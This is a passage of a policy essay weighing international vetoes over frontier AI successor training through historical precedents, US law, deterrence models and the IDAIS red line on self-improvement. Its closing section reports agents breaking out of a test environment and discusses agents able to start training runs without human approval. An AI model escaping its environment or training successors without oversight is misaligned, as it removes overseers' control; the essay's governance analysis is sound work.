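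Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning any of several causes might have been enough. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing firm conclusions from one case, and note that private companies now lead AI development. But the order of the steps would be just as awkward today, because if China had to reveal its chips before the United States accepted any limit on its own training, Beijing could make the same objection Moscow did.

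### Smallpox research in two laboratories

The United States and Russia allow the World Health Organization (WHO) to review some of their most sensitive research. After smallpox was eradicated, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the VECTOR centre in Koltsovo, Russia, kept the live virus with WHO's consent. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, authorised research there on certain conditions. An advisory committee that WHO convened in 1999 oversees all work with the live virus and the safety and security inspections of both sites.

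A scientific subcommittee can approve or reject each experiment a laboratory proposes. According to WHO, every live-virus proposal the subcommittee approved in 2013 and 2014 extended earlier work. The research programme for 2020 to 2023 was quite specific. WHO slides list genetic sequencing of 40 virus samples at the CDC and of 50 of the remaining 88 at VECTOR.

Some decisions concern a single technique. Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, reported that the committee had recommended letting both laboratories insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to test drugs, but the laboratories still had to wait for WHO's approval. According to a briefing by the People's Health Movement (PHM), which wants the remaining stocks destroyed, the committee also sees no need to keep the live virus for developing safer vaccines beyond the studies it has already approved.

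WHO has had much less success getting rid of the virus. Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* reported that a ten-member WHO committee agreed unanimously in September 1994 that the dangers of keeping it outweighed the research benefits. The Assembly set dates for destruction but kept postponing them. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and another review is planned for 2029 or sooner.

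In return for accepting review, the two governments can keep the virus with international approval. Other countries benefit because, as the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) explains, the research must serve public health and WHO members must have access to the resulting drugs, vaccines and tests. However, the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, and WHO could not take the virus from a government that ignored a refusal.

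The committee also cannot review work that nobody declares. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, outside the two approved laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that the Soviet Union had secretly developed smallpox as a weapon, partly at VECTOR.

The arrangement has nevertheless lasted more than 25 years and survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It shows that rivals can tolerate outside review of individual experiments. But the approved work is unlikely to give either government a lead over the other, whereas a successor model might.

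### Unanimous consent for exports

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies gave each other a veto over sales of sensitive technology to communist countries. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, including some computers. A member needed the agreement of all the others to sell a listed product under an exception.

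After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States used this rule to oppose nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy it kept until 1989. Allies lost sales as a result, even when their own officials considered a product harmless. The allies also complained for much of CoCom's existence that American reviews took too long.

CoCom had no treaty, so its decisions bound members politically rather than legally, and each government enforced them through its own export licences. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter controls that applied to China, despite American objections. Members stayed partly because they shared an enemy and partly because they wanted American aid and, later, access to American technology. A 1951 US law threatened to cut aid to countries that exported strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

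Checking depended heavily on exporters filling in their paperwork honestly. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, after falsely describing the tools in its export application. The sale came to light after an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom.

The allies in CoCom had accepted vetoes over sales to a common rival, but they gave them up after the Soviet Union collapsed. CoCom closed in March 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each government make its own export decisions. CoCom never controlled what a member could develop for itself, so it is a better precedent for joint decisions on selling AI chips than for a veto over American training.

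### American consent to enrichment and reprocessing

The United States has a more durable veto over some of its nuclear customers. Under a 1978 law, new cooperation agreements must generally require American consent before customers enrich or reprocess nuclear material that the United States supplied or that they produced with American fuel or reactors. Both processes can yield material for bombs.

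Japan's older agreement with the United States already required a joint decision before Japan could reprocess American fuel. In 1977 Japan had nearly finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai when the Carter administration, which wanted to discourage the use of plutonium worldwide, withheld its consent. After months of talks, the two governments settled on a trial in which Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of fuel over two years.

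Deciding case by case made it hard for Japan to plan. A 1988 agreement therefore gave advance consent for listed facilities for 30 years, although the United States could suspend it if the risk of proliferation or the threat to US national security rose significantly. Since 2018 the agreement has continued automatically, and either country can end it with six months' notice. For AI, advance consent could cover a series of similar training runs at an approved data centre, and the approving authority could keep the right to suspend it if a model turned out more capable than expected.

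South Korea wanted similar freedom but got less. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allows certain early steps in research on recycling spent fuel, but requires further talks and American consent before enrichment. In November 2025 the United States announced support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, though the announcement did not itself grant consent.

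These rights are legally binding, and customers accept them to get fuel, reactors and technology. Material that a customer has already received usually remains subject to them even if the customer leaves the agreement. The United States could try to sell AI chips on comparable terms, requiring buyers to ask permission before training a successor. That would give Washington power over its customers but give them none over American developers, just as Japan has no say over American enrichment.

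### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran's rivals a veto over specific purchases. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The seller's government needed approval through a "procurement channel" before Iran could buy listed nuclear equipment, or ordinary industrial goods that could also serve a nuclear programme. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 made this procedure binding.

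If a German company wanted to sell Iran a high-performance pump, the German government would submit a proposal describing the pump, its buyer and its intended use. A working group of the countries in the deal, including the United States and Iran, then had 20 working days to examine it, or 30 if a member asked for more time. One objection prevented approval at this stage, but if nobody objected in time, the group recommended the sale.

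After an objection, two members could refer the proposal to the deal's main commission, which also needed consensus. A favourable recommendation then went to the Security Council and took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days. An uncontested sale could take about five weeks. Counting silence as consent kept members from delaying sales indefinitely, but it would be risky for a training run that nobody had examined properly.

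Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the channel's first years. The group approved most of them and rejected a few, and others were withdrawn. Officials could check where an approved product ended up, but the channel could not stop smugglers who never applied.

When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it gave up its power to block Iran's purchases under the deal. The other countries kept the process for approving purchases going. Iran had accepted the veto on its purchases to escape sanctions, but it could not prevent the United States from reimposing US sanctions. Wasil takes the deal as evidence that international agreements are vulnerable to changes of political leadership.

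The deal's rule for punishing violations reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025. The Council failed to stop it, and the sanctions returned in late September. The procurement channel ended at the same time under Resolution 2231. Russia and China disputed that the process was valid.

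This partly solves the problem that divided Baruch and Gromyko, because nobody could use a veto to protect Iran. An AI agreement could likewise start a chip embargo automatically unless its council voted to stop it. But governments would still have to enforce the embargo, and Russia and China refused to accept the sanctions on Iran.

### Seabed mining and the power that stayed out

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the International Seabed Authority the power to approve mining beneath international waters. A company needs a member state to sponsor its application, which a technical commission then reviews. If the commission recommends approval, the Authority's Council can refuse only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of several groups of states. If the Council does not decide within 60 days, the application normally counts as approved. The drafters evidently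 worried more about unfair refusals than about harmful mining.

The Authority's decisions bind its members, which include China and Russia but not the United States. Companies gain an exclusive right to an area of seabed, which helps them raise money. By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, and it ended that year's session without having agreed on rules for such mining.

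President Reagan rejected the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, largely because of its seabed mining provisions. A 1994 agreement removed the requirement to transfer technology and offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Council of the International Seabed Authority, but the Senate never approved membership. American officials instead rely on a 1980 US law that lets them license mining in international waters.

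On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine the Pacific seabed. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that only the Authority could authorise such mining. The United States went ahead, and in January 2026 its ocean agency, NOAA, combined the exploration and mining applications into a faster procedure. The company then filed a new application for a larger area.

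The Authority still has some leverage because other subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts with it, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In July 2025 the Council asked its technical commission to look into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The Authority could act over those contracts, but it cannot cancel an American permit. Member states could refuse to process or buy the minerals if they were willing to pay more for other supplies.

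An agency for successor training would be in a similar position if the United States stayed out. The US government could openly approve a run, and companies based elsewhere might set up American subsidiaries to apply there. The Authority's critics can also point out that two decades of work on mining rules have not produced a working approval process. But the United States had refused to join long before that delay, so a faster agency might not have persuaded it to join.

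### How successor training compares

| Case | Rivalry | Strategic value | Ease of checking | Compensation | Ease of exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | High | Very high | Hard unless the Authority ran the plants | Shared technology and, later, American disarmament | Countries could seize local plants |
| Smallpox research | High | Low for the approved work | Good at the two laboratories, poor elsewhere | Permission to keep the virus | Easy |
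| CoCom | Low among members | Moderate to high | Moderate; companies could lie | American aid and technology | Easy |
| US nuclear consent rights | Low | High | Good for declared material | Fuel, reactors and technology | Hard for material already supplied |
| Iran procurement channel | High | High | Good for declared purchases, poor for smuggling | Relief from sanctions | Easy for the United States, costly for Iran |
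| Seabed mining | Moderate | Moderate | Good; mining ships are visible | Exclusive mining rights | A year's notice for members; the US never joined |
| Successor training | High between the US and China | Very high | Moderate for large runs, hard for research | Mutual restraint; perhaps access to chips or models | Easy if countries keep their chips |

Successor training most resembles the atomic programmes of 1946 because the main rivals think the technology could decide their security, each suspects the other of wanting to keep a lead, and the same equipment has peaceful and dangerous uses. The main advantage for international control today is that large training runs need chips that only a few companies can make, although the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 similarly argued that uranium was scarce enough to control.

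The consent powers that worked had easier conditions. Japan and South Korea depended on an American supplier that was also their military protector, and CoCom's members faced a common enemy. Iran did accept a veto by its rivals, but it was under heavy sanctions and got no comparable say over their nuclear programmes. China might accept some conditions in return for American chips. It is much less clear what anyone could offer the United States, unless American leaders came to think that Chinese restraint was worth accepting a veto over their own developers.

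Withdrawal would be a problem even if both governments signed. Finke notes that under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it. But a country that kept its chips could ignore that rule. American rights over nuclear material have outlasted changes of government better than other rules, and they still apply to the material after an agreement ends. Nobody has yet designed an equally lasting right over a model that its owner can copy.

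## Why states resist giving up the final decision

Governments that accepted foreign consent over strategic work usually depended on the country that held the veto. The United States depends on nobody in that way, and China is trying not to. Both can also appeal to national sovereignty, which gives the following argument against letting other states refuse successor training:

1. Frontier AI is vital to national security.
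2. Decisions about vital security must stay with a government that answers to its own people.
3. A foreign veto over training would take such a decision away from that government.
4. So no state should accept one.

### Testing the sovereignty argument

Most governments would probably agree that frontier AI is vital to security, and the hacking abilities of recent models make this hard to deny. But that doesn't mean most individual training runs are vital. A country with a comfortable lead could lose one run, or wait two months for it, without endangering itself. The Trump administration also doesn't always treat AI as mainly a security matter. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should approach it "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). If AI is mainly a source of economic growth, it is closer to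 trade, where countries have often accepted binding rulings by international panels.

Accountable governments have a case for keeping the final decision because voters can remove leaders who decide badly about training but can't remove a foreign inspector. In China, where voters can't remove the leaders, the case rests more on independence from foreign powers. At present, though, companies mostly make this decision, not governments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 against ceding sovereignty "to companies or the models they deploy", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). A government that took accountability seriously would first give its own regulator the power to refuse training, because rejecting both a foreign veto and a national licence leaves the decision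 with the developers.

An unconditional foreign veto would take a decision away from the national government. But states limit their own freedom in every treaty they sign, and they usually regard signing as a use of their sovereignty. How much control a veto takes away depends on details such as whether a government can override a refusal or leave the agreement.

The conclusion also doesn't account for what happens if every state refuses to give up the final decision. Suppose the United States and China each keep full control over their own training. If a Chinese model escaped human control, or gave Beijing a decisive military advantage, Americans would suffer from a decision their government had no part in. Under a reciprocal veto, each state would give up some control over its own programme in exchange for some control over its rival's.

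Whether a state should trade control over its own training runs for a say over its rivals' depends on what its government fears most. If it leads the AI race and most fears losing it, it gives up more than it gains. If it most fears that AI will escape control, it gains more, because that danger is much the same whichever country trains the model. In either case, a state that obeys a veto while its rival trains in secret gives up control of its own programme without gaining any over its rival's. The sovereignty argument is therefore a good reason to refuse a veto that is one-sided, hard to verify or impossible to withdraw from, but not to refuse every veto.

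### The American position since 2025

At the same Security Council meeting, on September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide (quoted in Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest" (meeting summary in United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). In February 2026 he told a summit in India that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

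The administration rejected global rules partly on sovereignty grounds, but it had other reasons too. Kratsios called concern about existential risks an ideological fixation, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links that rejection to this scepticism. It also points to a commercial aim, since an executive order on AI exports sought worldwide adoption of American technology and standards. Local governance in this sense lets a country decide how to use American models but gives it no say in how companies build them.

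President Trump repeated the rejection at the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, saying the United States would not accept a "globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Later that week he met President Xi Jinping, and the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel would give China a say in whether an American company may train a model.

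The American position on international authority has not changed since that summit. On November 19 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He was somewhat less dismissive of the risks than Kratsios had been a year earlier, calling AI "almost completely good" but saying it had "some bad elements" that required great care.

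China sounds more willing to accept international oversight and does not oppose it within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But Beijing risks very little by supporting oversight as long as Washington refuses it, so its stated position is weak evidence that China would let foreigners stop one of its own training runs.

### Obstacles in American law

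A president who changed course would often still need Congress. Two thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty, so if all 100 attend, 34 can block it (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026). A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement without the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2023), or by asking both houses to approve an agreement through ordinary legislation. However, the next president can easily abandon an executive agreement. Many agreements also need a law from Congress before American courts can enforce them (Congressional Research Service, *International Law and Agreements*).

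Even a treaty with Senate consent might not make an international agency's later decisions binding in American courts. The federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph and Edwards, 2006), a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and using it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the member countries agreed to permit. The United States had to ask other countries for permission for these uses, much as it would under an international approval system for AI training.

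In 2003 the United States applied to use about 10,000 tonnes. Two expert groups reviewed the application, the members deadlocked, and a special meeting in March 2004 allowed 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be newly produced. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. An environmental group sued, arguing that the members' conditions required the EPA to deduct existing stocks first.

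The court ruled that it could not enforce those conditions, because the members' later decisions were political commitments and not "law". Judge Randolph compared the decisions to members of a fuel-saving treaty later agreeing on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which nobody would think had changed the limit on American roads. If such decisions were law, he wrote, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty changes without the Senate, and either would raise serious constitutional problems. Legal commentators found this suggestion especially striking, according to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006).

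An AI treaty with similar wording would have the same weakness. If an international agency refused to approve a training run and the American government allowed it, nobody could use the refusal to stop the company in an American court. The United States might be breaking its international obligations, but other governments would have to respond through diplomacy.

The ruling is narrow. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that nothing in the Protocol suggested these decisions would bind domestic courts, and that the court was not deciding whether the United States must obey an international tribunal. The main opinion applied only "without congressional action". Congress could therefore order an American regulator to refuse a licence whenever the international agency refused consent. A company would probably challenge that law, and the courts would then have to face the constitutional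 question they avoided in 2006.

Congress has been cautious about open-ended commitments. After the Montreal Protocol's members agreed on a date for phasing out methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on October 21, 1998. Letting the American regulator make the final decision after considering the international agency's opinion would be legally safer, but the regulator could then ignore that opinion.

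The American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, reserves the final decision even more plainly. The president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if it "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The convention gives members no such right. The government must also get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause if a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection. A similar national security exception in an AI law could cover almost every important site, because a president could easily decide that foreign inspectors at a leading AI company might pose a threat.

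American reluctance also predates the Trump administration's views on AI. Ryan recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement for biological weapons after about ten years of work.

### When restraint pays

A simple game shows when two states would keep an agreement despite these doubts. Suppose each has promised not to train above a certain level without the other's consent. If both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. If one cheats, it gets 5 when the other fails to detect it and 0 when the other does, because it then loses the model and suffers sanctions. With a probability of detection p, cheating on a state that keeps its promise is worth

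5 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 5 − 5p

Restraint is at least as good if 5 − 5p is no more than 3, so p must be at least 40%. The payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If a secret lead were worth 20, detection would have to be at least 85% likely.

The 40% figure also depends on the other state keeping its promise. Suppose a state gets 0 if it keeps its promise while the other cheats, and each gets 1 if both cheat. Even with a 60% chance of detection, a state would then do better to cheat unless it was at least 50% sure that the other would keep its promise. Two states that each expect the other to cheat may therefore both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

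A shared risk of losing control makes cheating less attractive. Suppose a secret run that nobody detects has a probability r of ending in loss of control, which costs the cheater 10, and that detection stops a run before this can happen. Undetected cheating is then worth 5 × (1 − r) − 10r, or 5 − 15r:

| Risk that the government believes in | Value of undetected cheating | Detection needed for restraint |
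|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 40% |
| 2% | 4.7 | 36% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 14% |
| 15% | 2.75 | None |

A government that put the risk at 15% would have no reason to cheat, even if nobody was watching. But this depends on the government's own estimate, so one that doubts the risk is that high would be more tempted to cheat. In the earlier example, three detection methods combined caught only 23% of careful cheats. That would be enough to deter a government that put the risk at 10%, but not one that put it at 2%.

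Two governments can agree that the technology is dangerous, yet each may think its own engineers are more careful than the rival's. Any agreement between them then needs enough monitoring to deter whichever government is more confident in its own project. A worried government gains little from its own caution if it can't tell what the other believes.

### Enforcement against a great power

The payoff of 0 for detected cheating assumes that somebody can punish the cheat. The Internet Governance Project, a digital governance research group, argued against a global pause because, even with reliable detection, there would be "no way for complying governments to enforce the pause agreement" on a sufficiently powerful state. The same objection applies to a veto over training. If sanctions only reduced the payoff for detected cheating to 2, detection would have to be at least 67% likely to deter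 cheating. If sanctions had no effect, even certain detection would not deter it.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that a coalition that controlled the supply of advanced AI chips could deny outsiders the means to train models. It could also ban imports of AI services from outside and offer members access to its computing clusters.

This answer works for most countries, but not for the United States, whose participation the coalition would need, and only partly for China, which is trying to build its own supply chain. A better reply is that neither power has to force the other to comply, because each can stop restraining itself once it detects cheating. If both then race and get 1 each, the minimum required chance of detection rises modestly, from 40% to 50%. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted about three decades although neither side could force the other to obey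 it.

The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if other states can detect it before the cheater gains a decisive lead. It also does little to deter a government confident of winning the race. The MIRI team accepts that states with their own chips may abandon an agreement if they aren't sure they can stop a rival's project.

The Internet Governance Project raises a further objection, based on its attempts to promote a neutral body for identifying who is behind cyberattacks. It found that the difficulty was getting rival states to commit to such a body, not knowing what the body should do. The threat of a renewed race can help sustain an agreement, but it doesn't explain why a government that currently expects to win would sign one.

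### Weaker forms of consent

A government that would never sign an unlimited veto might accept something weaker. Suppose an American company applies to train a successor and China objects:

| Arrangement | What happens next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal veto | The run can't start, but the United States can refuse Chinese runs too | Either side can refuse a safe run to gain concessions on something else |
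| Right to delay | The run waits, perhaps for 60 days | A dangerous run can still go ahead |
| National override with public reasons | The run goes ahead if the US government explains publicly why it rejects the objection | A determined government can override everything |
| Veto with an expiry date | The run can't start until the veto lapses | Both sides can prepare to race when it does |
| Veto with withdrawal on notice | The run can't start until the notice period ends | Short notice gives the other side little protection, while long notice discourages joining |

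A reciprocal veto gives each side the most control over the other, but it requires the largest concession from whichever country is ahead. The country in second place could refuse all of the leader's applications until it had caught up. The treaty could limit refusals to listed dangers and let independent experts check the stated reasons, but governments might not trust the experts either.

The setback from a right to delay is more predictable. The treaty could cap delays at, say, 120 days a year in total so that a rival couldn't object to every run in turn. During a delay, the company could answer questions or run further tests, and the objecting government could try to persuade others. But a government convinced that the run might escape control still couldn't prevent it from starting once the delay ended.

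The national override fits the sovereignty argument best because an accountable government keeps the final decision. It would also avoid most of the constitutional problem in the methyl bromide case. The national security exception for chemical weapons inspections is already a kind of override, but its text doesn't require the president to explain a refusal in public. If a government had to publish its reasons, voters and other governments could judge whether it had seriously answered the objection. But some reasons would reveal secrets, and a government that cited only "national security" would explain very little.

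The drafters could attach a penalty to each override. For example, each time the United States overrode an objection, China could train one run of similar size without American consent. The US government would have to decide whether its own run was worth allowing a Chinese one. That might prevent casual overrides, but if both governments wanted to race, the rule would let them.

Expiry dates and withdrawal clauses help with accountability over time by letting a later government decide again whether it wants the limits, but they also make the agreement less reliable just when fears of a race are highest. A delay combined with a national override is probably the most that an American government could accept in the near future, and even that would conflict with Trump's current position. It would also be least useful against a government determined to go ahead with a dangerous training run.

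### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no company able to train a frontier model, so they would give up little by accepting a veto over such training, and they might gain some influence over decisions now made entirely elsewhere. At the Security Council in 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, asked for global rules to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Panama's foreign minister also called for an international regulatory framework. Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity.

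Ryan adds that many developing countries are especially exposed to AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks because their health systems have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak defences. He would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. They would then have a say before anyone applied to train a model, without having to examine each run.

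In September 2026, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global AI oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The coalition's support would make such a body more legitimate, but without the countries where frontier models are trained, it would have few training runs to approve or refuse.

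The MIRI team expects the monitoring costs of joining to weigh most heavily on smaller states, which have smaller economies and weaker intelligence services, and it wants richer members to share the costs. Some countries also hope to build frontier models later. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and language models and be able to audit the models it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A training ceiling could make the present leaders' advantage permanent, so countries with such plans would have more reason to join if membership included a vote or a share in a joint project.

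### Companies that lobby against joining

Companies can also push a government to stay out of an agreement. The MIRI team warns that developers would have an incentive to lobby against joining, because membership would impose safety costs that competitors elsewhere avoid. Companies in countries outside the agreement would have even more to gain, because they would keep the profits from risky training while the whole world bore the danger.

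Similarly, an industry panel whose members produced and imported all the methyl bromide in the United States joined the lawsuit over the chemical on the EPA's side, opposing stricter enforcement of the international conditions, according to Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006), the law firm that represented the panel. Companies that could not remove the international limits could still argue that the conditions attached to those limits had no force domestically.

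AI companies have more political influence than pesticide producers. By one estimate Axios published in the summer of 2026, about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, so investors and pension savers might oppose a foreign veto too. But Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that Amodei and Altman were going to the UN to ask for oversight just as Trump rejected it. A leading company may well prefer limits that also bind its competitors over limits that bind it alone. It would have much less reason to support an agency that could refuse its training run while a rival's went ahead.

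## Scientists' unofficial dialogues and the red line on self-improvement

Governments that refuse to give foreigners a say over training may still let their scientists discuss it. In a track-two dialogue, experts from different countries meet without formally representing their governments. They can raise ideas that a diplomat could hardly mention without seeming to concede them, and they can keep meeting when official talks have stopped. But they can't sign a treaty, open a data centre to inspectors or promise that their governments will listen.

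Scientists' unofficial dialogues on AI are usually compared to the Pugwash conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with contributing to several treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

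The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is probably the best evidence that scientists' unofficial dialogues can influence governments. At a Pugwash meeting in 1964, two American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet premier still rejected that argument in 1967, but his government signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Soviet scientists who had heard the argument may have helped to change minds in Moscow. The Soviet government also had other reasons to sign, such as the cost of missile defences, so it is hard to tell how much Pugwash mattered. Even if the meeting did contribute to the treaty, that took eight years.

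### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The main equivalent for AI began in October 2023 near Oxford. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. The idea of a check before training was there from the start. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes Bengio's call for developers to show that their approach is safe "before training and deploying". Russell added that developers who can't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

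The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its developers and regulators about any of this. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs immediately. They also proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met global standards. Robert Trager, another signatory, had proposed a similar certification scheme the year before.

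The scientists came closest to describing an approving authority in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. For models above certain "early-warning thresholds", states could also require independent experts to approve a safety case before any further training. A safety case here is a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States would try to recognise each other's procedures, and an international body would coordinate the national authorities. The plan is therefore mostly national regulation with mutual recognition, and the approval step is optional.

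The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about AI systems that deceive people. It called for compulsory safety evaluations, systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

A fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Its statement, published in full in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The scientists wanted a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, to require tests before release and delay some releases. They mentioned loss of control only at the end and did not mention self-improvement. Hacking was arguably the more urgent danger that spring. But less than two months later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that Claude might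 build its own next version "without human involvement", which the Beijing red line is supposed to prevent.

### What the red line forbids

The IDAIS Beijing statement rules out any AI that could "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. This includes building a different system that is at least as capable, so the red line covers a model that designs and trains its own successor.

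The statement is much less clear about what else counts as improvement. A model might speed up the code it runs on, write itself better instructions, or train a small model that is weaker overall but better at choosing experiments. If 500 agents each contribute one change to a new model, none of them has created it alone. A sensible reading would treat all the agents as one system, but the statement doesn't specify this. A broad reading of the red line covers every bug fix, while a narrow one might cover only the final training run.

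The wording of the red line also changes as people repeat it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and Duan, 2025) extends it to an AI system that improves "other AI systems", which closes the loophole about the small model. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers only systems that "significantly" improve themselves, and requires human "authorization" but not assistance. A run that a person approved but did not contribute to would comply with that version, but not with the original.

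The Beijing line requires human approval but does not specify whose. Read literally, it would allow approval by a chief executive, an engineer or a thief who had stolen the model. The rest of the statement suggests something stricter, since it makes developers responsible for proving that they will not cross the lines and gives domestic regulators a part in enforcement. But it does not make regulators the approvers. A supporter of any of the four arrangements could therefore sign it, as could a company that wanted to keep approving its own training.

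### A laboratory where AI writes the code

Suppose a company's agents have written 90% of the code for a successor and proposed its design. An engineer reads a summary, approves the plan and starts the training run. This is close to current practice. Stuff describes today's improvement cycles as "gated by human approval".

The company would probably satisfy the line as people usually understand it. A human explicitly approved the run, and other humans helped by setting the goal and supplying the chips. But suppose the agents made 10,000 changes since the previous model and the engineer has an eight-hour day to review them:

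8 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2.9 seconds per change

The engineer can refuse the run, but has no real basis for deciding whether to.

Der Spiegel (2026) is more reassuring, reporting that Anthropic's developers still have to check AI-written code line by line. This seems to contradict the estimate by Pistillo and colleagues that staff review a tiny fraction of what the agents do. Both could be true, because much of what agents do, such as running failed experiments, never ends up in production code. But those experiments help determine which design reaches the engineer for approval.

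The same company could also break the red line without doing anything unusual, because the line concerns what a system is able to do. Agents that hold the passwords for starting a large training run can train a successor without approval, even if they always ask first. To comply, the company would have to keep those controls out of the agents' reach, for example by requiring two employees with physical keys to start any run above a certain size. Inspectors could test this by ordering an agent to start a run without the keys. The test would not be conclusive, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, but keeping the controls out of agents' reach is a more definite requirement than "human approval".

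So a routine sign-off would satisfy the wording of the red line, provided the agents couldn't start without it, but it wouldn't achieve much if the person signing didn't understand the plan. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that companies should honour the Beijing line until they have a strong safety case, and that AI review can't replace human understanding in the meantime. Not all researchers accept this, and the paper cites a research agenda that aims to automate AI research fully, without human inspection.

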